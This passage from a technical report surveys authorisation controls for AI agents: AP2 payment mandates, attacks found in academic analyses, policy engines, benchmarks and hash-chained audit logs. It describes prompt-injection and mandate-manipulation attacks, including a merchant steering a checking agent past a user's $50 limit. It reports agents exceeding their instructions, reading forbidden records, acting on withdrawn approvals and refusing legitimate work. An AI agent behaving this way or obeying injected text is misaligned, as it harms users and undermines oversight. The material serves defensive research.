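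Google released version 0.2 on 28 April 2026. It added the full process for absent users and the two-mandate structure described above, which addresses several kinds of replay:

| Attempted reuse | Defence in version 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Using a payment mandate for another cart | The payment mandate contains the cart's hash |
| Using someone else's open mandate | Only the agent whose key it names can use it |
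| Pairing a closed mandate with a different open one | The closed mandate contains the open one's hash |
| Using an old checkout mandate after the cart has changed | The merchant compares it with the latest checkout |
| Using one open mandate for two purchases | The agent must not try again until it has a signed rejection |

The last defence is the weakest because it relies mainly on the agent's side. AP2's documentation suggests putting ordinary code in front of the agent's signing key, so that the model cannot sign a second purchase while the first is pending. But an attacker who controls the key could sign two $199 purchases, each within the $200 limit. The payment companies may refuse the second purchase, but version 0.2 does not require them to. An idempotency key would not block it either, because the two carts are different requests rather than a retry.

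### The FIDO Alliance and Verifiable Intent

When Google released version 0.2 of AP2, it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for passkeys. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents this as a way to keep the protocol independent of any one platform. Two of the alliance's working groups continue to develop the standard.

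The alliance also received Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that defines what a user has authorised and communicates it between companies. Verifiable Intent provides evidence of that authorisation, which a bank, card network or merchant can check without relying on another company's private logs. It links the user to a cryptographic key, records the limits and can show different companies different parts of the record.

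AP2 and Verifiable Intent overlap, since AP2's mandates are also signed evidence. In a dispute, an investigator can recompute the cart's hash, check both mandates and match each one to its receipt. The main difference is that Verifiable Intent is not tied to AP2, so a bank could use it to check purchases that agents made through other protocols.

Neither standard determines who pays when something goes wrong. According to AP2's documentation, the payment networks decide who is liable and can use the mandates as evidence.

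### Adoption by late 2026

Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 during their analysis, published in August 2026. Google's public code covered only part of the protocol. Developers can try the sample agents described in AP2's documentation, but these use simulated payment companies, so no money moves.

Other standards bodies and companies are building on AP2 or working on the same problem. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for the wider shopping process, has an AP2 extension in which the checkout mandate is meant to protect the business and the payment mandate is meant to protect funds. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is working on a way for companies to share what a consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). McConvey's *Ant International, Visa,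 Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) describes an effort to connect the competing systems.

PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because none is likely to. That forecast seems reasonable, but having several protocols creates a practical problem for payment limits, because a $200 limit protects the user only if every system that handles the purchase interprets and enforces it the same way.

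### A valid mandate for the wrong purchase

Aviv and colleagues, from Ben-Gurion University and the software company Intuit, looked for attacks on version 0.2 that would work without forging a signature. They identified 48 threats and assessed them in five deployment designs:

- one agent for the buyer and one for the merchant
- the same two agents, each with its own server for tools
- a team of agents on each side
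- a marketplace that represents many sellers
- a tool server shared by the buyer's and merchant's agents

Eight of the threats scored "high" in at least one design. With no complete deployment to test, the researchers built a testbed covering all five designs. They present five attacks that together use all eight threats.

In one attack, a user asks a shopping agent for a camera costing no more than $50. The buyer's side has a team of agents, and one of them is supposed to warn the user if a proposed mandate exceeds the request. An update to that agent's instructions now lets it accept exceptions that the circumstances seem to justify. The merchant takes advantage of this:

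1. The merchant's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "authorization headroom", and that the recipient will be known only at checkout.
2. The merchant's pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no recipient.
3. The shopping agent drafts an open payment mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on who receives the money.
4. The checking agent accepts the merchant's explanation and raises no warning.
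5. The trusted surface shows the $80 ceiling as headroom, and the user approves it.
6. The merchant charges $80 for the camera, and every signature and limit passes.

The signed records accurately show that the user authorised up to $80, but not that the user had asked for a $50 limit or that the merchant had supplied the reason for raising it. In a dispute, the records would probably help the merchant. Citibank's approvers had also genuinely approved a payment they misunderstood.

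The trusted surface showed the higher figure, so a careful user could have refused, but the studies of approval prompts give little reason to expect that every user would. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface reject any maximum above the user's limit, and any mandate that doesn't restrict the recipient, unless the user has explicitly authorised the change. To make that comparison, the trusted surface must get the original limit from a source the agent can't alter. The simplest solution would be for the user to type "$50" into the trusted surface instead of the chat.

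The other four attacks depend on more specific mistakes in the deployment:

- A fraudster with a stolen card runs a shopping agent that labels the payment low-risk and falsely reports that the cardholder has passed an extra identity check.
- An attacker supplies an identifier for AP2 in which the digit 1 replaces a letter l. A shopping agent that accepts near matches falls back to version 0.1 and loses the newer replay defences.
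- On a shared tool server, a competitor gives its pricing tool almost the same name as the real one. It collects transaction details from misdirected requests, then uses them to call tools reserved for the credential provider.
- A credential provider that serves many merchants keeps their tokens in one store without recording which merchant each belongs to, so one merchant can obtain a token for a rival's customer.

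Under AP2's specification, the trusted surface collects the risk information. According to Aviv and colleagues, Google's sample code instead has the shopping agent fill it in, and nobody checks where it came from.

### How the researchers scored the threats

A "high" score here does not mean that an attack is likely. Aviv and colleagues averaged a conventional severity score with a score for features specific to agents, such as autonomy and tool use, then multiplied the result by 0.97 because the attacks were demonstrations. Misleading the agent before it drafts a mandate, as the camera merchant did, scored

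(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2,

just above the threshold of 7.0 for "high". Replaying a mandate in the simplest design had a higher conventional severity of 8.9 but an agent score of only 4.0, which gives 6.3, or "medium". A company that fixed only the eight high threats would leave replay until later, although replay could be at least as damaging.

Eight outside experts scored a sample of the threats using the same method, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same severity band as the original ratings. This agreement suggests the method gives consistent results, but it can't establish how often the attacks would succeed against a real payment company. The testbed did not include card networks or banks, whose fraud checks might stop some of the payments.

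The researchers also wrote a scanner that looks for these weaknesses in a company's AP2 software. It found 14 of the 18 they tested it on. One of the four it missed was in the design with a team of agents on each side, where an agent can be misled before it drafts a mandate. The camera attack, which best illustrates AP2's main limitation, uses this threat, so a clean scan would be weak evidence that a deployment is safe from that attack.

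### Changed recipients in a batch of business payments

Businesses often pay suppliers in batches, and a supplier's bank details may change after someone has approved the batch. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the period when an agent has permission to pay either the old or the new recipient and the payment service cannot yet verify which is correct.

In one example, a batch contains four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The finance department approves the original payments, A₁ to A₄, and an alternative to each, B₁ to B₄, which sends the same amount to a different recipient. At most one payment may be replaced by its alternative. This permits five complete plans, each totalling 24 units: the original batch and four batches with one replacement.

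Suppose the department then decides to replace the first recipient, so the correct payments are B₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄. An attacker controls the agent and wants to send as much money as possible to the wrong recipients. The agent has valid permission for all eight payments.

A total budget of 24 would not help, nor would a maximum of four payments, because the attacker can stay within both. The department could add a limit on the total amount sent to replacement recipients. That limit has to be at least 12, or an honest agent could not make the 12-unit payment B₁. But B₂, B₃ and B₄ also add up to 12, so the attacker can send all three along with the outdated A₁. A rule that allows only one replacement blocks this:

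| Rule for replacements | Worst set of payments | Wrong payments | Wrong amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than 12 units in total | A₁, B₂, B₃, B₄ | All four | 12 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 24 |
| No more than one payment | A₁, B₂, A₃, A₄ | A₁ and B₂ | 12 + 4 = 16 |

### Why 16 is the minimum

The second set of payments is one of the five approved plans. If the department had decided to replace the second recipient instead of the first, A₁, B₂, A₃ and A₄ would have been correct, and the service would have had to pay them.

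The service receives the same requests, signatures, balances and times in both situations, so no rule can treat them differently without more information. Rejecting those four payments would stop an honest agent from carrying out an approved plan, but accepting them would let 16 units go to the wrong recipients when the department has chosen to replace the first plan.

The limit of one replacement also keeps the total amount of wrong payments to at most 16. The correct plan replaces at most one payment, so at most one original payment can be wrong. The service allows only one replacement, so at most one replacement can be wrong. The wrong original and the wrong replacement must be for different payments in the batch, and the two largest amounts are 12 and 4, which add up to 16.

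The same reasoning applies to larger batches. If up to q recipients may change and each replacement has the same amount as the original, the minimum worst-case loss is the sum of the 2q largest payments, or the whole batch if it has fewer than 2q payments. Zheng and colleagues call the total sent to wrong recipients "wrong-payment principal". It includes any money the company later recovers.

### Waiting for verification

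The risk disappears if the service can verify the correct plan before each payment is due. The finance department could sign the final plan and have the service reject any payment that doesn't match it. The service must require the signed plan, because a compromised agent would otherwise leave it out. If the department can revise the plan more than once, the service also needs a way to check that it has the latest version.

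Cancelling the old permissions works too, provided the cancellation takes effect before the agent can use them. Zheng and colleagues cite an audit of the City University of New York, where someone cashed an original cheque before the university stopped it. The university also paid the replacement and never recovered the duplicate $544.

Some payments may be due before verification is possible. If the service holds the rest until it can check them, the worst case depends on which ones have to go early:

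| Payments due before verification | Worst-case wrong amount |
|---|---|
| All four | 16 |
| The 12 and one of the 4s | 16 |
| The three 4s | 8 |
| None | 0 |

Holding back the large payment halves the worst case, while holding back two of the small ones doesn't reduce it. A finance department that can verify only some payments in time should therefore start with the largest.

### The evidence for ActWithin and its limits

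The example of 12, 4, 4 and 4 is the most favourable case possible for four payments with one change. Limiting the number of replacements reduces the worst case by a third there, and the mathematics allows no larger reduction for a batch of that size. Zheng and colleagues found smaller benefits when they used 356,613 payment amounts from IBM's simulated transaction data:

| Payments in the batch | Changes allowed | Reduction in worst-case wrong amount |
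|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 8.2% |
| 64 | 16 | 16.9% |
| 64 | 1 | 1.3% |

The two rules give the same result when all the payments are equal or when at least half of the recipients may change. The researchers invented the recipients and the possible changes, so the percentages are not estimates for real companies. They acknowledge that a finance department could set the same limit by hand. They contribute a proof of how much the limit helps, which matters more for such a simple rule than another piece of software would.

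A test of enforcement used MetaMask's framework for delegating payments from a digital wallet. In a local run with eight payments and up to two changes, all 37 permitted plans completed under both rules, and the limit on the number of changes reduced the worst case by 13.7%. A failed payment did not use up the allowance. A real system would also need to preserve the count of changes when somebody reissues the agent's permissions, or each new signature would permit another change.

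The researchers did not test ActWithin with AP2. AP2 can limit the number of payments under a mandate, but it has no built-in way to identify one payment as a replacement for another. In some deployments, AP2's restrictions on overlapping mandates might prevent the agent from holding usable permission to pay both recipients, in which case the problem would not arise.

The analysis assumes that an attacker already controls the agent and does not estimate how often that happens. The attacker could also use the single replacement on a wrong recipient, which would block the correct one until somebody intervened. Three of the four authors list an affiliation with FluxA, a payments company that could benefit from demand for such controls. The affiliation doesn't affect the proof, which readers can check, but it is a reason to want independent evidence that companies face this problem often enough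 to need a dedicated system.

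## Permission checks outside the model and what benchmarks show

The kind of check that AP2 applies to payments can cover any tool. The model proposes a call, and a policy engine checks the tool, the arguments, the requester and the current business records against its rules and allows the call only if it passes.

Research systems check permissions at different points. Some of those in Zhou and Zhang's survey check the tool call itself, while others check a browser's network requests or the processes a tool starts. The lower-level checks cover ways of acting that a tool call doesn't reveal, but it is harder to tell from a network request which business rule applies.

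### One rule and two calls

Suppose a company lets an agent pay supplier invoices. Its rule allows a payment only if:

1. the requester works in accounts payable
2. the recipient's account is the one on file for that supplier
3. the amount equals the amount on the invoice
4. the invoice is still unpaid

An accounts clerk asks the agent to pay a $1,200 invoice from Harlow Paper. The agent might send the money to the account on file or to a different one from an email claiming that Harlow has changed banks.

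| Condition | $1,200 to the account on file | $1,200 to the account in the email |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Passes | Passes |
| Recipient | Passes | Fails |
| Amount | Passes | Passes |
| Unpaid invoice | Passes | Passes |
| Result | Allowed | Refused |

Both calls use the same tool and amount, so a rule that only listed permitted tools would allow both.

### How ToolFence writes and enforces rules

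The company can write its invoice rule once because every supplier payment has to follow it, but a general-purpose assistant receives requests that nobody anticipated. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) therefore has a language model write rules for each request before the agent reads anything an attacker could have planted.

In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill file. ToolFence handles it as follows:

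1. A separate model reads the user's request and a trusted list of tools. It doesn't see emails, web pages or tool results.
2. It writes a permission to use the payment tool once, for $100, with a recipient taken from that file.
3. The agent reads the file, which names BillPay. It also reads a planted message that names Mallory.
4. The agent proposes a payment. Ordinary code checks the tool, the value or source of each sensitive argument, and the number of uses left.
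5. If the payment passes, the same step reserves the single use, and the payment goes ahead.
6. A successful payment spends the use. If the outcome is unknown, the use stays reserved until the system has established what happened.

The payment to BillPay passes, but the payment to Mallory fails because the name came from the wrong source. Text that the agent reads can supply data but cannot create a permission. The sixth step also prevents a lost confirmation from causing a double refund, as happened with the $480 refund, because the agent cannot use the same permission again for a retry.

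If the first set of rules omits a step the task needs, ToolFence sends the proposed call to an isolated model, which can approve a new permission for those exact arguments. The agent must then propose the call again, and the ordinary code checks it against the new permission.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four collections of attacks. With Alibaba's Qwen3-max as the agent's model, they got these results:

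| Test | How the attack reaches the agent | Successful attacks, without and with ToolFence | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Text in tool results | 21.2%, 0% | 66.3%, 64.3% |
| MCPTox | False tool descriptions | 38.1%, 6.1% | 67.2%, 65.4% |
| ASB | Tool results and stored memory | 40.2%, 4.2% | 71.5%, 67.2% |
| AgentLAB | Text spread over many steps | 76.3%, 29.4% | 62.4%, 61.1% |

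On 200 AgentDojo cases, ToolFence raised the average time from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds. CaMeL, an earlier design that runs the agent's plan in a restricted interpreter, also blocked every AgentDojo attack, but took 81.7 seconds and completed only 43.1% of ordinary tasks.

The argument checks provide most of the protection. When Li and colleagues removed them in a test with another model, Llama 3.3, successful attacks rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the reviewing model hardly changed the attack success rate, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, lower than with no defence.

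The reviewing model is also a weakness. In AgentLAB, attackers spread their instructions across several records so that the harmful action looks necessary for the job. The reviewer may then approve a permission that is too broad, and the ordinary code will enforce it.

### Resources, arguments and history

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to resources. A user who wants an agent to add a meeting on 15 October usually has to give it access to the whole calendar. With AC4A, the user can allow the agent only to create events on that date.

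AC4A arranges resources in a hierarchy, such as year, month and day. For each call, it works out which resources the call needs and subtracts those the user has granted. The call runs only if nothing remains. If an agent that may edit events on 15 October tries to move one to the 16th, the 16th remains, so AC4A blocks the call. The same permissions apply to agents that work through a web browser. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate the system on a game of tic-tac-toe and on a flight booking that involves a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. These case studies don't measure how many attacks it would stop.

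*Progent* (2025) describes a wrapper that checks an agent's tool calls. Developers write rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments, and choose what happens after a refusal. This approach would suit the recipient condition in the invoice rule. A model can also write the rules and revise them during a task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that malicious text in a tool result could then cause the model to loosen the rules. According to Zhou and Zhang, Progent requires approval before its rules expand, so this protection depends on the approver noticing the problem.

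*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language for rules that depend on earlier actions. In its main example, an agent may send the public part of a report to Alice once. Before the email goes out, Agenra checks that the text came from the tool that removes confidential fields, that the address came from the company directory, and that the agent hasn't already tried to send it. A failed attempt also counts, because the email may have gone out anyway.

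Computer-checked proofs cover Agenra's core, which decides whether a call follows the rules. They don't cover the Python code that passes calls to the core, or whether the rules express what the user wanted.

Rules that count earlier actions can behave unexpectedly when somebody edits them. Suppose an agent may delete file B once under its first permission and file A once under its second. It can delete A and then B. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either file. Because Agenra uses the first permission that fits, deleting A now uses up the first permission. The agent can then delete A again under the second permission, but it can no longer delete B.

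Shivakumar and colleagues built a check for such side effects and tested it on 51 rule changes they had written. It certified all 21 that kept every existing workflow running and none of the 30 that broke one. But it certifies a change that lets the agent send Alice's report twice, because every old workflow still works. A company would need a separate test for what the new rules permit.

For the agent that pays invoices, the four systems might use rules like these:

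| System | Example of a rule | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| ToolFence | Pay the account named in this invoice file, once | A model, for each request |
| AC4A | Create payments from the office supplies budget only | The user or an administrator |
| Progent | Pay only the accounts on this list, up to $2,000 | A developer or a model |
| Agenra | Pay once, using an account number from the supplier directory | The application's developer |

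### Agents that exceed their instructions

The ToolFence tests involve attackers, but agents also overstep when there is no attacker. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in October in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. The team, from Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, built 286 test tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the answer but also posts the user's private code on the forum under the user's name.

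The researchers ran each task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three agent frameworks, for 6,864 runs in total. They deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible. Agents took at least one forbidden action in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst. The rate among completed tasks was 19.1%, so completing a task did not indicate that an agent had avoided forbidden actions.

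Extra reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high effort). In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when somebody planted malicious instructions (17.6%). A filter that only looks for prompt injection would therefore miss many of these actions, while a policy engine could refuse them whatever their cause.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This correlation doesn't establish that consulting the user reduces overstepping, because agents may ask more often in tasks where the limits are easier to see.

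Every task in Zhang and colleagues' test came from a situation in which an agent had already gone wrong. Most office work may be less likely to lead an agent to exceed its authority, so they overstate their finding when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect this to happen in one. The test could also miss violations, since it counts only the forbidden actions listed for each task.

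### DeputyBench and the access behind a correct answer

An agent can follow its instructions exactly and still do something the person giving them had no right to request. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested for this version of the confused deputy problem in November.

Each DeputyBench task has two copies of a company's systems. For example, a new payment recipient may have passed verification in one copy and failed it in the other. In nearly every task, the request, tools, policies and all other records are identical. To pass, an agent must complete the work in the copy where it is authorised and do nothing unauthorised in the other, so an agent that always refuses or always complies will fail. Ordinary code scores the log of what the agent did, including the records it read.

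Zhao and Lin tried 11 model configurations on 100 difficult tasks. The best passed 59.8% of the pairs and the worst 10.3%. These four show how differently models fail:

| Model | Pairs passed | Only read a forbidden record | Took a forbidden action | Refused or deferred legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 59.8% | 5.7% | 2.0% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59.3% | 34.3% | 0% | 7.3% |
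| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.3% | 34.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 12.0% | 26.0% | 35.9% | 32.2% |

Gemini 4 Neon and GPT 6.2 Astra had the top two scores, which were statistically tied, but they did well on different kinds of tasks. On the 58 tasks that didn't restrict reading, Gemini passed 94.8% and GPT 50.9%. On the 42 tasks that restricted reading, Gemini passed 10.3% and GPT 72.2%.

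The payment example explains Gemini's low score. Suppose the recipient has failed verification. A careful agent looks up the payment policy, checks the verification record and refuses to pay. Another agent saves time by requesting the policy and the recipient's confidential bank record together. It also refuses once it finds the failed verification, but by then it has read bank details that the requester wasn't entitled to use.

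Every time Gemini broke a rule in the unauthorised copy, it read something too early but then correctly refused the forbidden action. If Zhao and Lin had ignored these reads, Gemini's score would have been 92.7% instead of 59.3%.

Early reading was the most common error across all 11 configurations. It accounted for 78.3% of the 1,115 violations in the unauthorised copies, and about four in five of these reads came at the agent's first step. Another 12.4% were changes or disclosures the agent made before it had enough evidence. The remaining 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that had seen the relevant facts. In 66.0% of the cases where agents failed to complete authorised work, they had never opened the record that would have settled the question.

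These shares depend on the mix of tasks. Zhao and Lin used trial runs of models to decide which tasks to keep, so the scores describe hard cases rather than typical office work. They therefore wrote a second set of 24 tasks and fixed it before testing any model. On the 12 of these tasks that restricted reading, four models' pass rates ranged from 30.6% to 86.1%. With a short checklist naming the policy and the conditions to confirm, all four reached at least 97.2%. Across all 24 tasks, only Doubao's improvement remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

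The checklist didn't show whether the conditions were met, so the models could evidently apply the rules once told which ones mattered. But someone had to write a suitable checklist for each task. A company that knows the conditions well enough to write one can often build them into the system that holds the records. That system would then block the early read regardless of what the model did.

The results suggest that not every read is harmless. UT Austin's scheme and Claude Code's auto mode both allow reads automatically. That is reasonable for most source code, but an agent that handles bank details or personnel files needs a permission check before it opens them.

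### Permission that lapses before the action

A policy engine can decide correctly and still allow an unauthorised action if the facts change before the action takes effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an approval and prepares to install new software. The approver then withdraws permission. The receiving service confirms that the software hasn't changed and installs it.

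He tested five models on 18 tasks in which an approval or another relevant fact changed partway through. The agents' instructions said that they could act only while the approval and its conditions still held. In some runs they received no signal of the change, in others they received a notice, and in others they had a tool for checking the current status. The table gives the number of runs, out of 36 unless stated, in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorised change:

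| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's service refused some requests. Without a signal, the agents often had no way to discover that an approval was no longer valid. But most also failed to use the status tool when they had one, so giving agents a way to check is a poor substitute for requiring the check.

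Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service making the change check the authority in the same indivisible step, so that nobody can withdraw the approval between the check and the change. This added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

Permission checks are harder when one service holds the approvals and another makes the changes. In one design, the approval service issues a reservation that permits one exact change, works once and soon expires. The short lifetime matters because the reservation remains valid until it expires, even if the approver changes their mind after it is issued.

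The check must also confirm that a single approval is both still in force and for the current version of the request. Suppose a supervisor approves a $480 refund, a clerk changes the amount to $530, and the supervisor approves the new amount but later withdraws that second approval. A badly designed check might test separately whether any approval is still in force and whether anyone approved the current version. The $480 approval passes the first test and the withdrawn $530 approval passes the second, so the system pays $530 without a valid approval.

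### Binding an approval to what runs

Santos-Grueiro also examined 17 security advisories for the agent products Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw. In five, an approval remained valid after a change that should have cancelled it. For example, a user approved running a script, and the product ran it after somebody had rewritten it. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something that the approval didn't cover. In one of these, the product displayed a command without all of its arguments.

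The approval digest that UT Austin teaches prevents a swap after approval, but it doesn't help if the approver saw a false description. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, points out that coding agents often write the description in their own approval prompts. An agent under an attacker's control can describe a harmless command and run a different one.

In Weng's design, a separate component between the agent and the computer writes the description from the actual command and ties the approval to a hash of that command. In tests reported in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), binding approvals to the action blocked every attempt to swap the arguments after approval or reuse an old approval, while all such attempts succeeded when approvals were unbound.

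Describing the command accurately is the harder problem. Weng tested a prototype on 1,330 commands that misuse ordinary system programs, and it let 10.0% through without prompting the user. On 28,798 examples of normal use, it marked 87.0% as impossible to assess, so the user would have to answer a prompt for each one. Trusting more programs would reduce the prompts but let more attacks through. The prototype also depends on the agent having no other way to run a command and being unable to tamper with the approval screen.

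Even an exact command can have a different effect later. If a manager approves "close all inactive accounts" when there are 12, the same command may close 300 the next day. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* proposes doing a trial run of risky actions first and tying the approval to the effect. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) similarly ties an approval to the state of the business records. In its example, an approval to pay an invoice is no longer valid if the company blocks the supplier before the payment.

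Cancelling the whole approval after every change would bring more prompts and therefore more approval fatigue. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cancels only the parts of the approval that depend on the change. For example, a user might book flights for two people with a $100 limit each. If one of them changes dates and the new fare is $120, the system prompts the user about that person's limit, and the other booking keeps its approval.

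### Wrong rules and wrong records

The main objection to policy engines is that they enforce their rules even when the rules or the data are wrong. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker changes Alice's address in the company directory, Agenra will correctly follow its rule and send the report to the attacker. AC4A relies on each application to identify the resources that a call affects. In one experiment, ToolFence's few remaining failures all came from a task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. The account came from a permitted source, so the check passed.

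Missing rules may be a bigger problem than false data. Most of the forbidden actions in Yang and colleagues' tests broke unstated limits, and a policy engine would also have missed them unless someone had written those limits down.

The objection is not a reason to leave the decision to the model, which usually depends on the same records. A company can at least test a fixed rule on old transactions and correct it. But a faulty rule makes the same mistake every time the case comes up, and an agent that makes thousands of payments can do a lot of damage before anyone notices.

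The objection does mean that the records a rule relies on need as much protection as the action the rule controls. If the invoice agent can also edit supplier details, it can enter the account from the email as Harlow Paper's and then pay it, and the payment will pass all four conditions. So the company has to deny the agent write access to supplier details and have someone confirm each new account with the supplier, using a phone number that didn't come from the email.

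## Audit trails, the EU AI Act and NIST's control overlays

When a faulty rule lets bad payments through, the company has to find out which payments the rule affected, who approved each one and where the money went. That depends on what the company recorded at the time, because it often can't reconstruct missing details.

### A usable record of one refund

This is how a shop might record the $480 dishwasher refund, with invented names and numbers:

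| Field | Entry | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Customer 2041, by email, ticket 8815 | Whether this customer owned the order |
| Agent | Refund workflow, version 12, with the model's name and version | Which software chose the action |
| Credential | ID rc-93, limited to order 5520 and $480 | How much authority the agent had |
| Policy version | Refund rules 7: allowed with approval | Which rules applied that day |
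| Exact arguments | Order 5520, $480.00, original card, key refund-7316 | What the workflow sent |
| Approver | Supervisor M. Osei, with a digest of the request she saw | Whether she approved these arguments |
| Time | Requested 10:02:11, approved 10:14:40, sent 10:14:42 | Whether the approval came first |
| Result | Provider accepted, reference P-66120 | What the provider replied |
| Observed change | Refunds on order 5520 rose from $0 to $480 at the provider | Whether the money moved, and how much |

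The credential field holds an identifier rather than the token itself, because anyone who could read the log could use the token. Without the policy version, an auditor couldn't tell whether a payment broke the rules in force when it was made or only rules the shop adopted later. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) has a sample log entry that also links each tool call to the agent's session and plan. With this format, an investigator could find every call that used a particular credential after the agent changed its plan.

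The result is the provider's reply to the request, while the observed change comes from a separate check of the provider's records. If the reply is lost, the result is "unknown", and only that check can show whether the customer has the money.

The shop also needs records of requests it refused or never answered. *Auditable Agents* (2026) recommends keeping allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls as distinct states. If the shop logged only successful payments, it would not know that the agent had tried three other cards first.

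### Why a chat transcript is not enough

If the refund agent delegates the payment to a second agent, the first agent's transcript would contain the request and the second agent's reply, but not the steps in between. Surapani and colleagues describe each tool call by the whole chain of people and agents whose authority it uses, which would link the payment to the original request.

A transcript can also mislead an investigator about what the agent knew. When a conversation grows too long for a model, the software around it often replaces older messages with a summary. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which such summaries kept on average only 17% of the conditions that users had set. Suppose a supervisor writes "don't pay until the dishwasher is back", the summary omits this, and the agent pays. Someone reading the full transcript would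 wrongly conclude that the agent ignored the instruction, and the shop would try to fix the agent instead of the software that wrote the summary.

An agent's explanation of its actions may suggest where to look, but an investigator needs separate evidence to confirm it. The model generates the explanation from whatever text it still has, and the explanation can be wrong, as when Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Shah and Kathrotia therefore have ordinary code write each record and keep the records where the agent cannot change them.

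### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash-chained log makes it harder to change a record unnoticed. Each entry includes a digest computed from its own contents and the previous entry's digest:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || recordᵢ).

H is the hash function, and || means joining the two pieces of text before hashing them. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀.

Suppose the log of a refund has four entries, and a clerk approved the clerk's own request. The clerk later edits entry 2 to name a supervisor as the approver. An auditor who recomputes the chain from the start gets these results:

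| Entry | Record | Stored digest | Recomputed digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund requested | h₁ | h₁ |
| 2 | Refund approved (edited) | h₂ | h₂′ = H(h₁ \|\| edited record 2) |
| 3 | Payment sent | h₃ | h₃′ = H(h₂′ \|\| record 3) |
| 4 | Change observed | h₄ | h₄′ = H(h₃′ \|\| record 4) |

The mismatch begins at entry 2 and continues to the end, although nobody changed entries 3 and 4. The clerk could replace h₂ with h₂′, but the stored h₃ would still depend on the old h₂. To hide the edit, the clerk would have to replace all three digests.

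Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute the hashes, and the new chain will pass every internal check. The auditor can detect the change only by comparing h₄′ with a copy of the original h₄ stored where the clerk cannot access it.

### What the chain cannot detect

Deleting the latest entries doesn't break the chain either, as *BioFirewall* (2026) notes for its own log. If the clerk removes entry 4, the first three still form a valid chain. The outside copy should therefore include the number of entries as well as the latest digest.

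The more often the shop makes that copy, the fewer entries an administrator could rewrite unnoticed. With an hourly copy, an administrator could rewrite nearly an hour of entries. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, suggests making an outside copy after every privileged action in high-risk settings. For payments, the other companies involved may already hold useful evidence, such as the signed receipts in AP2.

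A chain also contains only the entries written to it. If a thief sends a stolen token directly to the payment provider, the shop's log gets no entry and the chain remains valid. The shop's nightly comparison with the provider's statement would reveal that payment. False entries are a separate problem, because the chain protects them just as well as true ones.

### AEGIS

Yuan, Su and Zhao built a system that combines a policy engine with a hash-chained log. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback, and a prompt injection leads it to send a database command that deletes a table called "audit_log". Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, handle such calls as follows:

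1. Their software intercepts the agent's tool call before it runs.
2. It extracts the text from the call's arguments and searches it for 22 suspicious patterns.
3. It checks the call against the company's policies, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person.
4. If it holds the call, the agent waits up to five minutes while a reviewer sees the tool, the full arguments and the reasons for concern.
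5. It signs a record of the decision with the agent's own key and adds the record to the chain.

Because of the signature, producing a convincing replacement requires the key as well as the ability to edit the log, so an administrator who controls both can still do it.

AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in the team's test and wrongly flagged six of 500 ordinary calls, all of them database queries that resembled a known attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. AEGIS searches for known patterns and the test attacks came from documented techniques, so the perfect score doesn't indicate how well it would catch new attacks. It also cannot detect calls made outside the software it monitors.

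The log covers decisions and human reviews. It can prove that AEGIS allowed a $480 refund, but the shop would need the provider's records to prove that the customer received it.

### Recording what happens between tool calls

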